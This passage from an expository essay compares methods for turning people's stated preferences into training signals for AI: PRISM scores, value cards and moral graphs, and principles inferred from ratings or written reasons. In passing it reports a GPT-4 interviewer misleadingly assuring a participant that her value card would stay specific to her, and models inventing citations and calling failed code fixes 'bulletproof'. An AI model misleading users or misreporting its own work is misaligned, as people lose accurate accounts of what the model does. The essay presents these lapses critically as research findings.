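People have some knowledge of their own preferences, so poor self-knowledge, the most obvious explanation, can't fully explain why their statements and scores differ. If they didn't know what they respond to, their statements would not match their scores under any measure. But priorities in PRISM did match scores when other people's perceptions defined the attribute, and people's comments about length predicted how they treated it. More people asked for longer replies than for shorter ones, which also fits the scores. People may still be wrong about why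 a reply seems informative.

Poor measurement explains the results for text proxies better. A count of numbers and names is a poor measure of whether a reply is factual, so a person can sincerely want factual replies without rewarding a high count. Rewarding length is also consistent with wanting information, if longer replies contain more of it. However, the proxies for good writing and multiple viewpoints did correspond to what people perceived, yet people who prioritized these attributes did not detectably reward the proxies more. This is only weak evidence against poor measurement as the explanation, because the correspondence was slight and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect.

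Averaging could produce the same pattern. Other participants' ratings of a model combine many judgments, which cancels out much of the noise, whereas a text proxy has to capture the quality of a single reply. The ratings also cover only replies that people had chosen, so a model that is usually poor could get high ratings from its best replies. To separate averaging from better measurement, researchers would need several people to rate every reply on each attribute, including the rejected replies, and could then compare those ratings with text proxies for the same reply.

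Context affects what people reward. People rewarded length by 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and they penalized refusals less. Ines might want two sentences about opening hours and a full explanation of a dying fern, but she can't express that with a single slider. Context alone does not explain why one measure of an attribute matched her priorities and another did not, since all the measures came from the same conversations. Nor does it explain the differences between people, which barely changed when Chen and colleagues controlled for conversation type and prompt length.

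Measurement and averaging are therefore the most likely reasons the three measures gave different results, though PRISM can't show how much each contributed. Context and the small number of conversations help explain why one person's choices are so hard to predict.

### What a randomized test would add

Everyone in PRISM completed the sliders first, then scored replies, then wrote comments, so its evidence about format is observational. Chen and colleagues planned only some of their analyses in advance, and added the comparison of the three measures and the study of comments later. Their results concern short replies from 2023 models, and people may treat length differently when an assistant routinely writes several pages.

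They propose a controlled follow-up in which people state abstract and concrete preferences about the same qualities before scoring replies, and independent judges also assess the replies. Randomly assigning people to a format would directly test the effect of format. One group could rate how important it is that replies are informative, and another how important it is that replies include specific facts even if that makes them longer. A third could compare two example replies, and a fourth could write a paragraph about how much information they want. Everyone would then score the same replies, written so that length and the number of correct facts vary independently.

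If all four groups' statements predicted their scores equally well, the sliders in PRISM probably failed to predict the reward for length because none of them covered length. If the concrete statements predicted scores better, the format would matter. Chen and colleagues also suggest varying how distant the situation seems, since construal-level theory predicts that people think more abstractly about distant things.

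Such a study could compare groups using a few judgments per person, but learning what one person rewards would take many more. In the simulations based on PRISM, two estimates of how much weight the same person gave to length, each from about three conversations, correlated at 0.04. By a standard formula for how reliability grows with the number of observations, each estimate would need roughly 60 conversations for the correlation to reach 0.5. That number would be lower if the replies differed more in length than those in PRISM.

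## Turning interviews and comments into principles for training

A developer who has collected interviews, comments and scores may want to condense them into written principles that a model can apply to situations they didn't cover. A principle can fail at this by being too vague or too specific.

Suppose a developer drew the principles "respect autonomy" and "keep replies under 100 words" from Tomas, the bicycle repairer. Tomas now asks the assistant about his own knee. He takes a blood thinner, and his doctor has offered him either surgery or three months of physiotherapy. He wants to know which to choose. The model could set out both options and leave the decision to him, or it could recommend physiotherapy and explain why. The first reply respects his autonomy by keeping the assistant's opinion out of his decision, and the second does so by giving him the opinion he asked for, so the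 principle doesn't help the model choose between them. Tomas had customers' emails in mind when he asked for short replies, but to stay under 100 words here, the model might cut the advice to ask the surgeon about the blood thinner.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) illustrate the problem of vagueness with a parent whose child refuses to take his Ritalin. They had Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, pick the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn of the conversation. One principle it picked was to avoid giving the impression of medical authority, and the model twice replied that it could not give medical advice. Another was to favor the response most encouraging of life, liberty and personal security, which gives little guidance on what to do about the Ritalin. The example is an illustration rather than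 a test, because Klingefjord and colleagues chose it to show the advantages of their own method, which they demonstrated with a different model.

### What a value card records

Their method, *Moral Graph Elicitation*, has a language model interview people about a particular situation and summarize what matters to each of them on a *value card*. They define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend needs one that is open and may want one that allows an intimate conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value, because the person cherishes it.

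A card has a title, a short summary and a list of things the person pays attention to when choosing. The list makes an abstract word more specific. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all describe "honesty". "Epistemic Humility" is about noticing doubts and limits in one's own claims, "Honest Exchange" is about noticing how others could misread one's words, and "Embodied Authenticity" is about sensing whether one's words feel true to oneself. When Ines said she wanted her assistant to be honest, she probably meant something close to "Epistemic Humility", since an assistant that noticed its own doubts would check a plant before calling it safe for dogs.

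GPT-4 interviewed participants, who each picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old plays on the computer instead of doing homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider in its response. If people answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then asked what they, or the person they admired, had paid attention to. This brought the interview back to something more concrete, whereas a laddering interview would stop at an abstract value.

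### One card from first answer to final wording

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one interview in full. The participant had picked the abortion question, and her first answer included "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it." She called abortion murder. When the interviewer asked about a decision she had made based on these values, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. Looking back, she paid attention to how she had matured in her faith, how others would feel, and how scared she had been.

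When the interviewer asked whether these things helped her find the right path, she said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. The interviewer then asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes, in nearly the same words as the question.

Under the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card lists four things to notice: situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them.

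The participant approved the card only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. When she still refused, it asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The interviewer thanked her for submitting her value. The published transcript contains no revised card, so her condition appears to have been lost.

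The card also mentions loyalty and blessing, which she never brought up, and leaves out her concern for how others would feel. This may be because the system shows people an existing card when it judges that their new one matches it, so some of the wording could have come from another interview. The interviewer's assurance was also misleading. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same project, the goal was a single model for people of all ideologies and cultures.

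Her first answer disappeared. She thinks abortion is wrong, and a list of things to notice has no obvious place for that belief. Klingefjord and colleagues would call her answer ideological. They argue that many conflicts over values are illusory because one side is repeating a slogan, and that the value behind the slogan is easier to share. This is plausible for party slogans, but a person who says life is sacred may be stating exactly what she values.

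### Which card is wiser?

After the interview, participants judged cards from other people. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who had moved from one card to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. In one story, a parent gives up "Inspiring Discipline" for "Igniting Curiosity" after realizing that the point of discipline had been to give the child a sense of achievement. If most participants agreed and few thought the reverse, the pair became a link in the *moral graph*, a map of which cards people consider wiser in which contexts.

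Klingefjord and colleagues define card A as wiser than card B in a context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. That may be because A clarifies what really mattered about B or balances it with other concerns.

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. A card scores high if people consider it wiser than other high-scoring cards. Suppose people judge "answer first, then explain" wiser than "be brief", and "say what you checked" wiser than "answer first, then explain". The two winning cards have each won once, but with PageRank's usual settings, "be brief" scores 0.18, "answer first, then explain" 0.34 and "say what you checked" 0.47. "Say what you checked" therefore ranks above "be brief", although nobody compared the two. This assumes that people who agree with both judgments would also consider "say what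 you checked" wiser than "be brief", an assumption they say needs more research.

The ranking is meant to bring out expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. Among 60 participants who had had an abortion or considered one, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy", produced by 22%. As judgments from more participants came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but the evidence is one card from about 13 conversations.

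### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues ran the trial with funding from OpenAI. The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. They typically took about 15 minutes, and 97% of them reached a card. After merging, the graph had 85 cards and 100 links, so most people shared a card with others.

| What participants said | Share |
|---|---|
| The process represented them well | 89.1% |
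| Their card had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| The merged card represented them well | 95% |
| They learned something about others' values | 70.3% |
| They gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| The process clarified their thinking | 71% |

Two comparison groups of 300 people each used Pol.is, a platform on which people submit short comments and vote on one another's. Participants in the moral graph trial gave higher ratings than these groups on every question that Klingefjord and colleagues report. The researchers object that voting on comments leaves it unclear what people have agreed to. They cite "The AI should be fun", a comment that an earlier project of this kind presented as a shared value.

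These ratings concern the process, because no participant had used a model trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike. Klingefjord and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they write in an appendix that 89% of people whose card ranked lower endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. Elsewhere they say the question was whether a person's card had ended up in a fair position, and people can consider a result fair while still preferring their own card.

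Participants also saw a mix of cards from their own question and the other two, and chose the ones that would be wise to apply to their own question. They chose 38.2% of the cards from the same question and 38.3% from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalize to new situations. But if a card about abortion suits a question about rioters' weapons equally well, the cards may be less specific than they are meant to be. The system also showed people cards that resembled their own, which may have masked differences between the questions.

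### Steering and the standard of wisdom

The evidence that the interviewer did not steer people is indirect. A language model rated how ideological each first answer was, and people with very ideological answers felt as well represented afterward as everyone else, which suggests the process didn't alienate them. But people will also feel well represented by a view the interviewer has talked them into. The 71% who found the process clarifying may have discovered a value they already held or formed a new one, since even chatbots told not to recommend anything shifted people's value ratings in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

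The stories are a bigger risk, because GPT-4 had to write each one so that the change looked like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people, and suggest using real stories from participants' chats instead. Researchers could test this by writing equally persuasive stories in both directions and randomly assigning people to read one. If most people who read the reversed story also thought a parent had become wiser by moving from curiosity to discipline, the link in the graph would reflect GPT-4's skill at storytelling. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that only 2 of 71 possible links dropped out because participants disagreed about the direction, but this is weak evidence of shared values if the stories produced the agreement.

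Klingefjord and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody can call one value wiser than another without a standard of wisdom. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they argue that people can recognize a change as an improvement without appealing to an ultimate rule. For example, a parent can see that curiosity helps a child more than discipline does without first deciding whether morality is about duty or happiness.

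This works when both cards serve the same purpose, but in the example that purpose came only from the story. A parent who wants discipline because a child should keep his promises even when bored would deny that discipline was ever about achievement. Klingefjord and colleagues would call this parent's move to curiosity a "shift in focus", and they try to leave such moves out of the graph. However, GPT-4 decides which pairs of cards share a purpose. The method also can't resolve cases where people's judgments form a circle, which happened once in the trial. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest a vote or separate models for such cases.

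### Principles from reasons and from general wishes

Most developers have far more ratings than interviews. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI*, has a language model guess which principles would explain people's choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how such guesses can go wrong with the example of a user who complains of a "flurk" in his "glooben". Both replies ask what he means, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator explained that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase his concern in English. A model given only the choice might infer instead that people like detail.

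Bell and colleagues therefore derive principles from what people wrote. Their *contextual principles* come from the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated replies. Their *general principles* come from what people wrote in PRISM's opening survey about how an AI should behave. A language model rewrites each text as one or more principles, a program groups similar ones, and a language model summarizes the most typical ones in each group. The rewriting can lose details. In a published example, someone asks for an AI that is friendly, ethical, able to learn from past conversations and always respectful, but the rewritten list leaves out respect.

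Contextual principles then compete on how well they predict people's picks:

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9).

A principle that is relevant to 100 comparisons and right about 70 scores 70/(100 + 9), or 0.64. If Ines's rule about dogs were relevant to three comparisons and right about all of them, it would score 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25. Bell and colleagues added the 9 to penalize principles that rarely apply, but a rule that rarely applies can still prevent the worst mistake. They score general principles by how similar the wordings within a group are, as a rough sign of consensus. This score does not measure how many people hold a principle or how much they care about it.

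The two kinds of text emphasize different things. Bell and colleagues counted how many texts contained keywords for each theme.

| Theme | Reasons for choices (HelpSteer2) | General wishes (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factuality | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |

An annotator comparing two harmless replies has no reason to mention safety, as with honesty in Ines's grid. But the datasets also come from different people doing different tasks, so the format is only one possible cause of these gaps.

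The final constitution takes five principles from each source. These include giving clear, step-by-step instructions, being impartial, and avoiding false or harmful information. For comparison, Bell and colleagues used the older method to infer ten principles from the HelpSteer2 picks without the reasons. Nearly all of those ten concern detail, structure and clarity.

When 51 people compared the two constitutions, 41 personally preferred the new one and 10 the older one. For governing AI in the United States, 40 favored the new one and 10 the older one, with one tie. The result was less decisive on whether a diverse community could accept each constitution, with 25 people rating the new one higher, 10 rating the older one higher, and 16 rating them equally. Bell and colleagues report this last result as a 71% win rate, which excludes the ties.

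When another 50 people rated individual principles without seeing the full lists, the advantage disappeared. The older method's principles scored slightly higher on every measure, though most of the differences were not significant. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people comparing two lists notice what one lacks, whereas hardly anyone objects to a single principle such as "Directly answers the user's specific request". Average personal agreement was about 4.5 out of 5 for both methods, which leaves little room for differences. The same people might therefore seem to want an ethical constitution or seem indifferent, depending on how a researcher asks them.

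Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the model trained on the new constitution and in 37% of replies from the other model. The models performed about equally on tests of knowledge and social bias.

### Why a list does not settle conflicts

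To create training data for these models, Bell and colleagues had a language model judge which of two replies better followed one principle, chosen at random from the constitution. If two principles conflict, the one that applies to a given pair is therefore random. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) argues that any plain list of principles has this gap, because it names things that matter but needs a further rule to turn them into a decision.

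Suppose Tomas's assistant drafts two replies about his knee. Reply A sets out both options in 90 words. Reply B takes 150 words to recommend physiotherapy and warn him about the blood thinner.

| Principle | Favors |
|---|---|
| Keep replies under 100 words | A |
| Respect autonomy | A |
| Mention serious risks | B |

A wins by majority vote. Priority vote instead follows whichever relevant principle has best predicted people's past choices. If that principle is "mention serious risks", B wins. A language model that reads the whole list and picks a reply could choose either, for reasons not in the list. Even the votes are uncertain, because another model might rate B as more respectful of Tomas's autonomy, since he asked for a recommendation, and the majority would then favor B.

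Clifford and colleagues measured such disagreements on three datasets of choices between AI replies, including PRISM, using six language models. They inferred principles from some choices and used them to predict others. With the same principles, majority vote and a language model acting as judge picked the same reply 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The judge matched 64.5% of the recorded choices and majority vote matched 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues suspect that the judge does better partly because preferences already built into the model affect its picks, in which case the principles do not fully explain its accuracy.

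Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle was relevant, they agreed on which reply it favored 72.2% of the time. A single model gave the same answer on repeated runs 80.5% of the time. Most of the disagreement between models may therefore come from inconsistency within each model, but some of it reflects different interpretations.

A list of principles may predict people's choices accurately without containing their actual reasons. Two models inferred different principles from PRISM, and their lists predicted new choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. One list included a principle favoring replies that expressed understanding of the user's concern, and the other included one about advice on managing cash flow. Some of the choices may also have come from people who had no settled view.

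Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones and rewriting others using examples where they failed. Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions, such as giving specific details unless the user asks for brevity. Agreement between majority vote and the judge rose to 78.4%, and majority vote became almost as accurate as the judge. Agreement between models barely changed. An exception would help with Tomas's word limit, which could become "keep replies under 100 words unless that would leave out a serious risk", though a model would still have to decide which risks are serious.

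A moral graph addresses part of this problem by ranking cards separately for each context, such as a user in distress. Klingefjord and colleagues propose that a model identify the context and retrieve the highest-ranked card. People or a language model would then rate how well each reply follows that card. Raters could still interpret the card differently, as the models did with Clifford's principles.

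### Problems people notice while using AI

Developers can also ask users what went wrong. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers who used language models in their work kept diaries of moments when a response did not fit the situation. They recorded what they asked for, what they got, how they tried to fix it and whether that worked. They then met in workshops of about three hours to discuss why these moments mattered.

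The diary entries were mostly concrete. Models invented authors and links, and ChatGPT called code fixes "bulletproofs" when they did not work. One participant asked broadly about antislavery movements and got mostly American material. When the workshop leaders asked what had been at stake, participants named more abstract values, such as research integrity, respect and sustainability. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that people experience misalignment less as abstract ethical violations than as unexpected responses and breakdowns in a task or conversation.

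The questions probably contributed to this result. Diary questions about a particular response will collect particular complaints, and the workshop explicitly led people from events to values. The sample was also small and came from the researchers' academic networks. But participants could record ethical complaints in the diary, and at least one entry described a bad answer that was also an ethical problem. A participant who was planning a study had asked for advice about handling distress. The model objected to excluding people in a mental health crisis, because the study would miss certain experiences. A developer who filed this under "task errors" might overlook the danger to those people.

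Some participants wanted to respond to misalignment by using the model less or not at all. People who stop using an assistant no longer score it or comment on it, so training data will underrepresent the people who disliked it most.

### From a person's words to a training signal

The methods differ in what they ask, how abstract the answers are, and what would be left of the answers in training.

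| Method | Question | Level of answer | What reaches training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Graph Elicitation | What should ChatGPT consider here, and what do you notice in such choices? | Abstract title, more concrete list | Highest-ranked card for the context, as proposed |
| Contextual principles | Why is this reply better? | Mostly concrete, such as detail or clarity | A summary that predicts enough picks |
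| General principles | How should an AI behave in any task? | Mostly abstract, such as fairness or safety | A summary of similar statements |
| Principles inferred from picks | Which reply is better? | None from the person; a model guesses the reason | Guessed principles that predict picks |
| Diaries and workshops | What went wrong, and why did it matter? | Concrete events, then abstract values | Nothing in this study; participants designed controls for users |

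In the first three methods, a language model rewrites what people said before it can affect training. People can check the new wording more easily if they also see how it would affect the model's replies. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to generate replies from the cards and ask participants whether the replies expressed their values as they had meant them. If the woman whose interview ended in "Religious Adherence" had seen a reply that encouraged a Muslim user to follow his faith, she would have noticed at once that her condition was missing.
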